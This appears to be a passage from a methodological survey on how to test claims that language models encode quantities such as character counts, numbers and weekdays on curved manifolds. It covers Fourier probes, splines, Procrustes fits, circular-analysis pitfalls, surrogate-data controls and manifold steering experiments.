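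*Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2024) had already reported the same fast periods in a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on addition. Slow waves raised the scores of all the numbers near the answer, and fast waves raised the scores of those with the right remainder. For 15 + 93, the five strongest waves in the model's final scores were enough to produce a peak at 108. A model trained on addition from scratch used only slow waves and was less accurate. The pattern also appears outside arithmetic prompts. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) reports that probes built from sine waves could decode numbers in ordinary sentences in six models from three families.

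A spike in a Fourier plot is weaker evidence than a working probe that a model encodes remainders. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) found spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every model it examined, but only some of the models encoded remainders cleanly. Removing the links between numbers and their surrounding text from the data made probes worse but left the spikes in place. A model that encodes the inputs cleanly may still not encode the answer cleanly. *Rethinking Evaluation* reports that in a small Llama model trained on arithmetic, a probe recovered the last digits of the two inputs 87% and 98% of the time, but recovered the last digit of their sum only 12.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

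The number helix and the character-count helix are therefore separate claims, even in Llama-3.1-8B, where researchers have reported both. Because a number token such as "42" contains its digits, researchers can use decimal notation to predict which periods to look for before fitting a curve. A line's character count isn't written in the text, and line breaking doesn't favour multiples of ten. The count curve bends slowly and turns only once per line, and a helix of that kind would also fit a random walk. The ideal helix that Todd and colleagues fitted to counts, and later used as a training target, needs its own evidence.

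### Splines and rigid shapes

If there is no reason to expect a helix, a spline assumes less. A cubic spline consists of short cubic curves that join smoothly at points called knots. To fit one through the per-count means $m_v$, we look for the curve $s$ that minimises

$$\sum_v \lVert m_v - s(v)\rVert^2 + \lambda \int \lVert s''(v)\rVert^2\,dv$$

The first term is the distance from the means, and the second penalises bending. If $\lambda$ is 0, the curve goes through every mean and copies all the sampling noise. If $\lambda$ is very large, the curve becomes a straight line. A researcher can choose a value in between by testing how well the spline predicts means left out of the fit.

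A spline can follow almost any smooth path, so a good fit is evidence only that the path is smooth. A spline is more useful as a baseline for comparison with a helix. If a helix with the same number of coefficients predicts the held-out means no better than a spline, there is little reason to call the curve a helix.

Procrustes alignment is stricter than either. It takes an ideal shape and allows only shifting, rotating, reflecting and uniform scaling to match it to the data. Let the rows of $Y$ be points on the ideal shape and the rows of $X$ the corresponding means, both centred. We want the rotation or reflection $R$ and the scale $s$ that minimise $\lVert X - sYR\rVert^2$. A standard matrix factorisation, the singular value decomposition, gives the answer:

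$$Y^{\top}X = U\Sigma V^{\top}, \qquad R = UV^{\top}, \qquad s = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)}{\lVert Y\rVert^2}$$

Suppose four means lie at (2, 0), (0, 1), (−2, 0) and (0, −1), and the ideal shape is a circle. Regression on a sine and a cosine fits them perfectly, because it can stretch the circle into an ellipse. Procrustes alignment must keep the shape a circle. The best radius is 1.5, which misses every point by 0.5 and leaves 10% of the variance unexplained.

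Regression is the fairer test of what the model could read, because a later layer that applies a linear function can use an ellipse as easily as a circle. Only the rigid fit tests claims about distances, for instance that all neighbouring counts are equally far apart. Procrustes alignment also helps when two curves have different axes, such as curves from separate halves of the documents or from different models. But the number of independent rotation angles grows quickly with dimension, reaching 15 in six dimensions, so a handful of points can match by chance.

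### Modell's Manifold Probe

In these methods the researcher chooses functions of the count and measures how well they predict the hidden states. We can also do the reverse and ask which functions of the count the hidden states predict. An ordinary linear probe tests only one function, the count itself. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) introduced the Manifold Probe, which searches for every function of the count that the hidden states predict.

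Suppose that each hidden state $x$ is the sum of a point on a curve, which depends only on the quantity $z$, and a remainder that is independent of $z$. The probe looks for a function $f$ and a set of weights $w$ that agree as closely as possible:

$$\min_{f,\,w,\,b}\ \sum_i \big(f(z_i) - w^{\top}x_i - b\big)^2 + \lambda_w\lVert w\rVert^2 + \lambda_f\int f''(z)^2\,dz$$

The function $f$ must have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data, because otherwise the best solution would be to set everything to zero. The $\lambda_w$ term keeps the weights small, and the $\lambda_f$ term is the same penalty on bending as in the spline. The probe first finds the best function, then the next best one that is uncorrelated with it, and so on.

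A second stage finds the directions that encode these functions. For each $f_k$, it regresses the hidden states on $f_k(z)$ to get a vector $u_k$, and the estimated curve is

$$\hat\phi(z) = u_1f_1(z) + u_2f_2(z) + \cdots + u_df_d(z)$$

This stage is necessary because the weights that best predict a quantity also cancel noise, as in the earlier two-dimensional example, so they may not point in the direction in which the means move. Regressing the hidden states on the function recovers that direction.

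The uncorrelated functions also show whether the curve bends. If the values lay on a straight line, no function uncorrelated with $z$ would be predictable from new hidden states, so each extra function with an R² above zero on test data is evidence of another embedding dimension. This depends on the remainder being independent of $z$, which is doubtful for character counts. Long words are common at the start of a line, so a direction for word length could make some function of the count predictable even if the count itself were not represented on a curve.

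Modell tested the probe on the release dates of 29,503 songs, films and books from 1950 to 2020, fitting it to half of them and evaluating it on the rest. The hidden states came from Llama 2-7b, at the last token of phrases such as "Queen's Bohemian Rhapsody". The functions were splines with 280 knots, or four per year, so their smoothness depended mostly on the penalty, whose strength Modell set from the data.

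At every layer, the most predictable function was nearly the year itself, which an ordinary probe would have found, but the others were new. Modell rotated the top five functions at layer 16 so that each was large over only a short stretch of years, and the rotated functions roughly corresponded to decades. Their R² on the test works ranged from 0.34 to 0.44. The model therefore represents a work's decade, but only roughly, since more than half of the variation in each function is unexplained.

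Modell also used the curve to change the model's answers. Adding a multiple of $\hat\phi(z)$ to the hidden state on a title made the model more likely to give a release year within two years of $z$. The effect peaked at layer 8 or 14, depending on the work's decade, and was gone by layer 20. The model still completed the prompt with a year about as often as before, except when the target was in the 1950s. Modell compared this steering with no steering, but not with steering along a straight line, so it may not have worked because of the bends in the curve.

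### Comparing a list of shapes

Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, also predict a shape from the hidden states, but they choose the shape in advance. The researcher specifies the ideal distance between every two values. For dates on a circle, for example, this is the length of the straight line between two points on the rim. Multidimensional scaling turns the distances into coordinates, and regression finds the linear map $W$ from hidden states to those coordinates. The score is the stress on hidden states that the fit did not use:

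$$S = \frac{\sum_{i<j}\big(\lVert Wx_i - Wx_j\rVert - d_{ij}\big)^2}{\sum_{i<j} d_{ij}^2}$$

Tiblias and colleagues report $-\log S$, where $S$ is the stress, so a higher score means a better fit. They compared seven shapes, including lines, circles, half circles and separate clusters, on prompts about time. Dates fitted a circle best, durations fitted a line with logarithmic spacing, and questions about seasons fitted a set of clusters. When the dates were randomly shuffled, the circle's score in Llama-3.2-3B fell from 1.93 to 1.00, so the method does not find a circle regardless of the data.

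The scores of rival shapes were often close. For dates in the same model, the circle scored 2.27, the half circle 2.15 and the line 1.85 under repeated resampling. The researchers needed 500 rounds of resampling to separate the leading shapes, and suggest a model may hold several valid geometries at once.

Much of this has a simpler explanation. A curve made of several waves looks different in different projections. One pair of its dimensions may show a circle, another a half circle, and some weighted sum of all its dimensions is nearly a straight line. The linear map can pick out whichever projection fits the chosen shape. Low stress for a circle therefore means that a later layer could extract a circle from the hidden states, but the whole curve may have another shape.

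The data can also affect which shape fits best. When the question had only two possible answers, warm or cold, almost every shape fitted equally well because two clusters have no order. The durations in the prompts were spaced roughly logarithmically, so Tiblias and colleagues say the logarithmic line might be an artefact of their dataset.

### Looking for curves without labels

All these methods require researchers to know in advance which quantity to study. Sparse autoencoders do not, so they might reveal curves that nobody thought to look for. But the pieces of a curve are hard to find because they are scattered through a dictionary of thousands or millions of features.

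Bhalla and colleagues tested this on artificial data made from 48 known shapes, such as circles, spheres and helices. With about four features active at a time, a small group of features could rebuild each shape. Allowing fewer active features split the shapes across unrelated groups, and allowing more spread each shape over many redundant features. They also found redundant features in Llama-3.1-8B with all five types of autoencoder they trained, which matches the result of allowing more active features.

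The features that belong to one curve may also point in quite different directions. Engels and colleagues found the ring of weekdays by clustering features with similar directions, but Bhalla and colleagues found that this method didn't separate features for days, colours and temperatures. Grouping features that were active together worked better. Bhalla and colleagues fitted an Ising model, taken from physics, which gives each pair of features a coupling after allowing for how often each is active and for the influence of the other features. Features with a positive coupling tend to be active together, and those with a negative coupling tend not to be. Both kinds of coupling can indicate a shared curve. A negative coupling can do so because features for opposite ends of the curve are never active at once.

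Grouping features by these couplings recovered curves for temperature, colour and political bias, and a new one for how uncertain scientific measurements are. Bhalla and colleagues still call such recovery unreliable because one feature can respond to several things.

Michaud and colleagues simulated crowding, in which one curve takes up most of a dictionary's features, and this would also hide rarer curves. It happens if adding features to a common curve keeps helping more than adding them for rarer concepts. On points from hollow spheres, extra features kept helping past 10,000, but when the distance from the centre varied, they stopped helping at about two per dimension. Few features in a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B had a near-duplicate, which is some evidence against mass crowding. But the researchers did not know how rippled curves, such as those for character counts, would behave.

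### What t-SNE and UMAP distort

Two popular plotting methods, t-SNE and UMAP, can also display hidden states without labels. They are designed to keep each point near its original neighbours, but they preserve larger distances less accurately.

t-SNE turns each point's distances to the other points into probabilities that they are its neighbours. It adjusts the scale for each point so that all points have about the same effective number of neighbours, which the user sets. It then moves the points on the page until their neighbour probabilities there roughly match the original ones. UMAP builds a network of nearest neighbours, also with a local scale for each point, and arranges it by pulling linked points together and pushing others apart.

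Because of the local scales, crowded and sparse stretches of a curve can look equally dense, so if high counts lie closer together than low ones, the plot may not show it. Cluster sizes and the gaps between clusters are unreliable for the same reason. Either method can also cut a continuous curve into pieces or bend a straight line, and where this happens can change with the random start or neighbour setting.

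These distortions are particularly harmful for count curves because ringing is a pattern in the similarity of distant counts, which t-SNE and UMAP largely ignore. The axes also don't correspond to directions in the hidden state, so a researcher can't remove or replace the part of a hidden state that a plot shows. A plot from either method can suggest that the data fall into groups, but a researcher has to confirm this using distances in the original space.

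### Judging a fit

A fair comparison between two curves requires the same number of free coefficients in each. A cubic spline with five interior knots uses nine functions of the count, including a constant. A helix with four periods also uses nine if one of the periods is 2, because the sine with that period is zero at every whole number. Choosing the periods from the data gives the helix extra freedom. A researcher who tries 50 periods and reports the best one should also try 50 arrangements of the spline's knots, or choose the period on one set of documents and test it on another.

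The values left out for testing should come in blocks. If we leave out a random 20% of counts, about 96% of them still have at least one immediate neighbour in the fit, and any smooth curve can fill such small gaps. Leaving out every count from 61 to 80 is a harder test. A helix with a period of 10 has to predict two full turns across that block, while a spline would pass straight across. With a period of 150, the same block covers less than a seventh of a turn, and both curves may do well. Telling them apart then requires a much longer block, or one at an end of the range. The test tokens should also come from new documents.

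A report of the fit should include the error on individual tokens as well as the error on the means. No function of the count alone can fit the tokens better than their per-count means do. In the earlier example, with variances of 4 between counts and 96 within them, a curve that captures 95% of the variance of the means leaves an error of 96.2 on the tokens, and one that captures only 80% leaves 96.8. The error on the means shows which curve fits better, while the error on the tokens shows how little of a typical hidden state either curve describes. To express the error in characters, we can assign each new token to the nearest point on the curve and compare that point's count with the true one.

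## Guarding against views chosen after seeing the data

Even when a curve fits new data well, its shape can depend on a choice the researcher made earlier, such as which layer or components to plot. Six principal components give 15 pairs for two-dimensional plots and 20 triples for three-dimensional ones. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, so a researcher who looks at every layer can choose from 640 three-dimensional views. Trying three ranges of counts and two definitions of the count raises this to 3,840, and including or excluding the first token of each line doubles it to 7,680. The researcher can also rotate each three-dimensional plot to any angle.

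Suppose a view has a 1% chance of looking like a striking helix when there is no helix. Among 640 independent views, about six would look striking, and the chance of finding at least one is 99.8%. Real views are not independent, because neighbouring layers hold similar hidden states and two triples can share two components. But even if the 640 views were equivalent to only 40 independent ones, the chance would still be 33%. Someone who sees only the published plot cannot tell how many others the researcher looked at.

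Some figures involve less choice. Gurnee and colleagues plotted PCs 1 to 3 and then PCs 4 to 6, so they did not pick the best of the 20 possible triples. Kitouni and colleagues, in their work on atomic nuclei, fitted a helix to the part of the projection that looked most like one. This was reasonable because they wanted to stretch or widen the helix and see how the network's predictions changed, but a close fit to that part is little evidence that the whole sequence is a helix.

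The choice of text can also affect what a direction seems to represent. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the sentences that most strongly activated a given neuron in BERT, an early language model from Google. In one dataset these sentences often shared an obvious theme, but in another the same neuron seemed to stand for a different theme. The same happened with weighted sums of neurons. Each dataset covers only a small part of what people can write, and sentences with similar vectors tend to have similar meanings, so the most extreme sentences in almost any direction can seem to share a concept. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommended testing hypotheses on several datasets. For character counts, that means rewrapping source code or court rulings as well as web prose.

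### Choosing and confirming with the same data

Using the same data to choose a view and to confirm what it shows is a problem, though looking at many views is harmless in itself. Neuroscientists call this reuse of data circular analysis, or double dipping.

In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues showed the problem with brain scans of people judging pictures of objects. They used all the scans to select voxels (small cubes of brain tissue) that responded differently to different conditions. They then split the scans in half and used one half to train a classifier to tell, from the selected voxels, what kind of object the person saw and which judgement they were making. On the other half, the classifier was over 90% accurate at both tasks. The results were just as good when the researchers replaced the scans with random numbers.

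Splitting the data had not helped because the voxel selection had already used the test half. Selecting voxels without the test half brought accuracy on the random numbers down to chance. On the real scans, accuracy for the judgement also fell to chance, while accuracy for the kind of object fell to about 75% and remained significant. The original analysis could not show which of the two findings was real. A researcher makes the same mistake by using all the documents to pick a layer and three components, and only then splitting the documents to test for a helix.

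Selection can also distort a real effect. Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a brain region that responds equally to conditions A and B but not to D. When they selected voxels by the difference between A and D, the region seemed to respond more to A than to B, and this false difference was significant at the 5% level in 20 of 100 simulations. Similarly, a real curve of counts may look rounder or more evenly spaced than it is if the researcher chose the layer because its plot looked neat.

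Of 134 brain-imaging papers from 2008 in five leading journals, 57 contained at least one circular analysis, and another 20 gave too little information to tell. Kriegeskorte and colleagues did not conclude that the papers' main claims were wrong, because a claim may not depend on the distorted result. Double dipping can also happen without bad intentions. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* describes researchers who switch between preliminary plots and tests for months, until they lose track of which came first.

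### The dispute over rotations in motor cortex

The closest precedent for the argument about helices is a dispute over the brain activity of monkeys. In 2012, Churchland, Cunningham and colleagues, in *Neural population dynamics during reaching*, reported that activity in motor cortex rotates while a monkey reaches for a target. They averaged each neuron's firing rate for each type of reach, kept the top six principal components, and searched within them for a plane that showed rotation. It takes eight numbers to specify a plane in six dimensions, so there are a great many to search. Their method, jPCA, finds one by fitting

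$$\dot{x} = Mx, \qquad M^{\top} = -M$$

where $x$ is the position in the six dimensions and $\dot{x}$ is its rate of change. The condition on $M$ forces the predicted movement to be at right angles to the position, as it is for a point going round a circle. jPCA then returns the plane where the fitted rotation is fastest. It returns a plane even if the data hardly rotate, so a plot of that plane needs a measure of how well rotation describes the data.

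Churchland and colleagues had several such measures. In nine datasets from four monkeys, the activity rotated in the same direction for every type of reach, even for reaches in opposite directions. The jPCA plane held 28% of the variance on average, close to the 29% that PC2 and PC3 hold together, so it was not a minor part of the data. Shuffled data did not rotate. Simulated neurons that tracked the hand's velocity showed no consistent rotation, and neither did recordings from the monkeys' muscles. The researchers argued that motor cortex works as a dynamical system, in which the current state drives the next one, and that its neurons do not simply represent features of the movement.

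Lebedev, Ossadtchi and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings*, reanalysed one of these datasets, with 218 neurons and 108 types of reach. They found that the neurons reached their peak activity in roughly the same order whichever way the monkey reached. To test whether this order was enough to produce rotations, they simulated neurons with bell-shaped responses of random size, each peaking 1 millisecond after the one before. jPCA found circles in the simulated activity, but none when all the neurons peaked together.

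(The circles appeared only after they made the responses start later in some reaches than in others. By default, jPCA subtracts each neuron's average response over all reaches, which leaves little to analyse if the reaches are nearly identical.)

These simulated neurons resemble the ten character-count features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which are also bumps that peak one after another. Lebedev and colleagues then used ordinary regression to turn the monkey data into a circle, and again to turn it into a figure of eight. Both regressions worked on types of reach left out of the fit, because the neurons fired in much the same order in those reaches and any shape built from that order carried over. Success on held-out data therefore can't show that either shape is the right one.

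The defenders' best replies don't depend on choosing a plane. *Tensor Analysis Reveals Distinct Population Structure* (Seely, Kaufman and colleagues, 2016) had already treated the recordings as a three-way table of neurons, types of reach and times. In idealised linear models, such a table is simplest across neurons if the neurons represent outside variables, and simplest across types of reach if the activity follows its own dynamics. Among existing models of motor cortex, only the dynamical ones matched the recordings. One of the original researchers later helped develop a stricter control, using artificial recordings that kept the real correlations across times, neurons and types of reach. The real recordings showed stronger rotation than the artificial ones.

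Other groups have found rotations too. *Neural population dynamics in human motor cortex during movements* reports them in two people with the motor neurone disease ALS, who moved a cursor with a finger. Three kinds of shuffling that preserved the complexity of each channel's signal removed the rotations.

The cause of these rotations is less clear. *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller* describes rotations both in motor cortex and in the part of the brain that processes touch and body position, recorded while monkeys corrected for a push on the arm. The rotations could therefore come from a loop through the senses rather than from motor cortex alone. Kuzmina, Kriukov and Lebedev (2024), in *Neuronal travelling waves explain rotational dynamics in experimental datasets and modelling*, attribute them to waves of activity that travel across the brain.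 Researchers can use the rotations without knowing their cause, as *Methylphenidate modulates motor cortical dynamics and behavior* does by treating them as a large signal whose nature is still under study.

The rotations are present in the recordings and are stronger than some simpler properties would produce, but a plot of a rotating plane does not show what mechanism produces them. Dyer and Kording argue more generally that any result of this kind is compatible with many possible realities.

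### A ring in a language model

Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, ran into a similar problem in a language model experiment where the right answer was known. A teacher model wrote ordinary text while Jerpelea pushed its hidden states along one of eight unrelated directions. The active direction changed about once every 20 tokens, always to one of its two neighbours on a ring. Jerpelea then trained a small transformer on the text alone and averaged the transformer's hidden states for each of the eight directions.

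In layers 9 to 11, the averages for the eight directions formed a ring in the correct order in the top two principal components. Jerpelea calls this result a trap. Just after a switch from direction 2 to direction 3, the hidden states may still carry traces of direction 2. This would mix a little of each direction's neighbours into its average, which alone can produce a ring. When Jerpelea used only tokens from before the first switch in each document, the ring in the PCA plot disappeared.

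Jerpelea then looked for a ring outside the top two components by fitting one cosine and one sine wave to the eight averages in their known order. The waves explained 38% of the variance at layer 11, which is weak evidence by itself because the same fit explains 29% (2/7) on average across all orderings of eight centred points. But the true arrangement fitted better than any of the other 2,519 ways to arrange eight items on a ring. Even if layer 11 were picked as the best of the model's 12 layers, the probability that the true arrangement would rank first in at least one layer by chance is at most 12 in 2,520, or about 0.5%.

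The best control was a second small transformer, which Jerpelea trained on text that used the same eight directions but could switch from any one to any other. In that model, the ring order ranked in the middle of the 2,520 possible orders. So the PCA plot was misleading in both cases. It showed a ring when each direction's average included data from its neighbours, and it didn't show the weaker ring that the model had learned.

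### Fixing the view on half of the documents

Comparing means from two halves of the documents tests for sampling noise. The same split can also guard against a view chosen from many. The researcher makes every choice using only the first half, including the layer, components, range of counts and viewing angle, then plots the second half on the same axes and reports that plot whatever it looks like.

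Choosing a view on one half of the data and testing it on the other rules out a shape that comes only from searching through noisy views. Kriegeskorte and colleagues point out that the researcher can also explore the first half in any way and fit models of any complexity. This protection is lost if the researcher dislikes the result, goes back to the first half and then tests on the second half again. Cross-validation repeats the split several times, and the researcher has to repeat the entire selection for each split.

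The check can't rule out an explanation that applies to both halves. A smooth path will be smooth in both, just as the figure of eight carried over to new reaches. If every document is wrapped at 150 characters, neither half can separate the count from the number of characters remaining.

### Shuffling the counts

Shuffling tests whether the labels matter. There are two ways to do it, and they have different effects on a PCA plot.

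One check is to shuffle the counts among individual tokens and compute new means, which then differ only by sampling noise. If that noise spreads evenly over 4,096 dimensions, the top six components of 150 such means hold only about 5% of their variance. The figure for Claude 3.5 Haiku is 95%, but a long random walk comes close to that, so almost any smooth path would exceed the shuffled figure just as easily. Such percentages are not unusual in other fields either. Hadid, Abdelhedi and colleagues (2026) note in *From Signals to Trajectories*, a guide to PCA for recordings of human brain activity, that five to seven components often account for 80 to 90% of the variance, even in data with very many dimensions.

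The other way is to keep the 150 means and shuffle the labels among them. PCA then returns the same points and percentages, because it doesn't use the labels. Shuffling changes only measures that depend on the order, such as the length of the line that joins successive counts. If the means follow any orderly path, a random order will almost never give as short a line as the true order, so the test will be highly significant whatever the path's shape.

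Shuffling suited Jerpelea's question because the claim was about the order around the ring. For character counts, few people would doubt that 42 lies near 43, and the claim is usually about a helix, a period or a ripple. Shuffling destroys the smoothness between neighboring counts as well as that structure, so if the real data do better than the shuffled data, either could be the reason.

### Smooth artificial data

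A fairer comparison uses surrogate data, which are artificial points that share the real data's undisputed properties. To test for a helix, a researcher could generate 1,000 random paths of 150 points each, with the same distances between neighbouring points as the real means. The researcher runs the whole analysis on every path, including the search for the most helix-like triple of components, and records the best score. If the best score from the real means is higher than 990 of the 1,000, chance and smoothness of this kind are unlikely to explain that score. The test accounts for the number of views searched because the artificial paths go through the same search as the real data.

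The result depends on what the artificial data keep. At the extreme, they could keep all the inner products between the means. Let the rows of $M$ now be the centred per-count means, and let $Q$ be a random rotation of the hidden-state space. Then

$$(MQ)(MQ)^{\top} = MQQ^{\top}M^{\top} = MM^{\top}$$

PCA coordinates depend only on this matrix, so the rotated points give exactly the same plot, and the plot cannot distinguish the model's curve from this surrogate. Evidence that the curve is more than an expected pattern must therefore come from a property that the surrogate lacks.

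| The artificial data keep | They also reproduce | They can still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Distances between neighbouring counts | Waves, horseshoes and a single helical turn | Similarity that becomes positive again at long distances |
| Average similarity at each distance | Ringing | Coarser spacing towards high counts |
| Every inner product | The entire PCA plot | The curve's relation to the model's weights |

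The last row matters because a random rotation preserves the points' arrangement but moves them to directions that the model's weights were not trained to read. The boundary heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku align the count curve with the width curve, and we would not expect them to do this for a rotated copy. Evidence from the weights can therefore support a claim that no PCA plot could.

Choosing what to keep requires judging what is already known. Rubinov (2023), in *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, argues that researchers often present known facts as new discoveries because they don't test their claims against a model that includes those facts. He estimates that this problem has affected more than 3,000 studies of brain networks in a decade. For count curves, the comparison model should include smoothness. Whether it should include ringing is harder to decide, because ringing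 is evidence of packing when compared with a random walk, but is expected if we already accept that similarity depends on distance in that particular way.

### Untrained models and rival quantities

Some structure in a plot may come from the architecture, the tokenizer or the text. To test for this, a researcher can repeat the analysis on the same text using a copy of the model with random weights. If the same curve appears, training was not needed to produce it. If it doesn't, the curve depends on training, but the model may have learned something other than a count, since training changes almost everything about the hidden states.

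Jerpelea's second transformer is a stricter control because it had seen the same eight directions and lacked only the ring. An equivalent control for line breaking would be a model trained on the same prose with line breaks at random places, so that counting characters would not help it predict them. Training a large model this way would take a lot of compute, but it might be practical for a small one.

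The last check is to run the same search for a rival quantity, most obviously the token index (the number of tokens since the line break). This means looking for the best view of the token index over the same layers and components, not just plotting it on axes chosen for character counts. It also helps to subtract from each hidden state the average for its token index, then recompute the mean for each character count. Any curve that remains must come from something other than the token index. If the curve disappears, the result is harder to interpret, because the two quantities rise together and the subtraction also removes part of any real count signal.

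### Exploratory plots and what to report

Plots are still worth looking at, because PCA can reveal patterns that nobody had thought to test. Carroll and colleagues, for example, trained transformers to work out a linear rule from examples in the prompt. Such a model can memorise the rules it saw in training, or learn a general method that also works for new ones. The researchers ran PCA on the models' outputs from throughout training, leaving out the ideal versions of these two solutions. When they then projected the ideal solutions onto the PCA axes, the difference between them was correlated with PC2. The first two components explained only 27.5% of the variance, much less than in the plots of counts, but the plot was informative because it matched something outside the data used to make it.

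Researchers can also use a plot to make a prediction. If the prediction turns out to be right, as it did when Gurnee and colleagues predicted more boundary heads, that is better evidence than a closer fit to the first plot.

Agreement between different measures also helps, provided they could have disagreed. *Context Is King* (2026) examines rings that a prompt imposes on a set of concepts. Its main measure compares all the distances between the concepts with those expected on a ring, so it doesn't depend on a chosen view. Across eight models, higher scores correlated with cleaner rings in PCA (rank correlation 0.93) and with better answers about which concepts were neighbours (0.83). The paper acknowledges that these correlations are not independent of model size. Larger models may do better on every measure.

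For a plot of counts, readers need enough information to judge how much choice went into it:

- All the leading components, with the share of variance each one holds, and the share of the total variance among tokens that lies between counts.
- The same scale on every axis. In a random walk, PC6 is only a sixth as wide as PC1, and unequal scales would hide this.
- Individual tokens on the same axes as the means. Dyer and Kording show a round cloud, a set of clusters and a line drawing of a dinosaur that all have the same principal components.
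- The result at every layer the researcher tried, even if only as a row of small plots or a graph of scores on new documents.
- The text, the line widths, and any tokens or counts left out, with the reasons.
- At least one smooth surrogate, put through the same search and drawn in the same way.

Todd and colleagues follow part of this list. They plotted individual tokens from Llama-3.1-8B, before and after two kinds of fine-tuning, by projecting them onto one fixed helix. The shared target makes the three plots easier to compare than three separate PCA plots would be. But because they chose a helix as the target, the plots are better evidence of how closely the tokens follow it in each model than of whether a helix is the right shape.

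The researcher should say which choices they made before looking at the data and which they made after. Kriegeskorte and colleagues suggest marking the affected results in the figure itself as a last resort, if no unused data remain for a test.

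## Testing whether the space between the measured points means anything

A spline fitted through the per-count means has a point for 42.5 characters as well as for 42. People who draw such a curve, or who move a hidden state along it to change what a model writes, usually assume that the points between the means represent intermediate values. *Spokes, Not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) calls this the continuous manifold assumption.

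A curve drawn through the measured means is meaningful between them only if natural inputs produce hidden states there and the model treats those states as intermediate values. One condition can hold without the other. For instance, noise might scatter hidden states into a gap while later layers treat each of them as the nearest measured value. The days of the week are a good test case because the gaps between their seven means are wide.

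### Times of day on the weekday circle

Engels and colleagues found circles of days and months, but the days appeared only as the corners of a heptagon, with no points between them. To look for intermediate values, they gave Mistral 7B phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". They projected the hidden states from layer 30 onto the top two principal components of the plain day names. "Very early" moved each day's point towards the day before, and "very late" moved it towards the day after.

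This addresses only the first requirement, because they plotted the shifts without testing whether the model used them. In another experiment, they used prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", moved Monday's hidden state to many positions inside and outside the circle, and recorded which day the model ranked highest. The answer depended on the angle, so the model uses the angle to determine the day. But the highest-ranked day is always one of seven, so this experiment could not reveal a value between two days.

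### Steering along a fitted curve

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, recorded the probability of every day instead. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and, for each correct answer, averaged the layer 28 hidden states at the last token. They fitted a closed spline through the seven means, then moved the hidden state along it in 50 steps from one day's mean to another's. The probability shifted smoothly from each day to the next. When they moved the hidden state along a straight line between the two means, the probability jumped between days that are not adjacent, which they call teleportation.

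They also fitted a curve through the model's normal outputs, averaged by answer. The table shows how well distances between hidden states matched distances along this curve, and how far steering moved the outputs off the curve.

| Quantity | Match in distances, spline | Match in distances, straight line | Departure from normal outputs, spline | Departure from normal outputs, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
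| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The steering comparison isn't entirely fair, because steering along the spline changed only the top 64 principal components of the hidden state, while steering along the straight line replaced the whole hidden state. An experiment in the other direction avoids this problem. Wurgaft and colleagues chose a smooth path of outputs and searched for hidden states that would produce it, starting the search from the straight line. For weekdays, the path they found matched the spline with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for the straight line.

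These results are good evidence that the order of the days along the curve matters to the output, but weaker evidence that the space between the means does. A path from Monday to Thursday passes through the means for Tuesday and Wednesday, where we already know what the model should answer. Between two means, the model divides its probability between the two days, which a simple blend of their hidden states could also produce. Ages are the quantity most like a character count, but the match in distances for ages used only the 91 means.

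Bhalla and colleagues also report smooth changes in output between Wednesday and Thursday. *MAxBench* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) samples points evenly along such splines, including in the gaps between measured points, and scores what the model then writes. The splines steered the model about as well as the best other methods. But one of its main scores only measures whether the text mentions the concept, so a model with seven separate states could do well by naming any day.

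### Seven steps around the ring

Gupta and colleagues used the same kind of spline but steered much earlier in the model. They studied Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL, using 20 sentence templates such as "On Monday, she missed her train", each with all seven days. They changed the hidden state of the day's token at layer 2 and measured the effect at the full stop, at layer 28 of 32 in the first two models and layer 42 of 48 in GPT-2 XL. If $h$ is the original hidden state, $m_d$ the mean for the day in the sentence and $s(u)$ the point at position $u$ on the spline, the new hidden state is

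$$h' = h - m_d + s(u)$$

If the ring were a continuous scale, equal moves along it should change the output by similar amounts. In Llama-3.1-8B, the output changed little near each day and quickly between days, like a staircase with seven steps. Steering at layer 28 gave a smoother response. When the researchers steered at layer 2 and followed the effect through layers 3 to 31, the steps became sharper with depth.

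They also measured how sensitive the layer-28 hidden state is to small changes at layer 2, using a grid of points covering the ring and the space around it. At each point they computed the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every layer-28 entry with respect to every layer-2 entry. Its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, summarises the sensitivity to changes in all directions. The norm had seven minima, one at each day, and low sensitivity also extended outwards from each day like the spokes of a wheel.

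The next table shows how many times more sensitive each model was between the days than at them.

| Direction of the change | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the ring | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| Random, at right angles to the ring's subspace | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| All directions (Frobenius norm) | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

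The effect along the ring is large in two models and supports the claim that behaviour changes in steps. Gupta and colleagues also take low sensitivity as a sign that natural inputs produce hidden states in that region, because earlier work found that small changes to natural hidden states often have little effect. The evidence for this second claim is weaker, since overall sensitivity differs by only 12% in Llama-3.1-8B and hardly at all in GPT-2 XL, and the researchers acknowledge that low sensitivity may not reliably identify natural hidden states.

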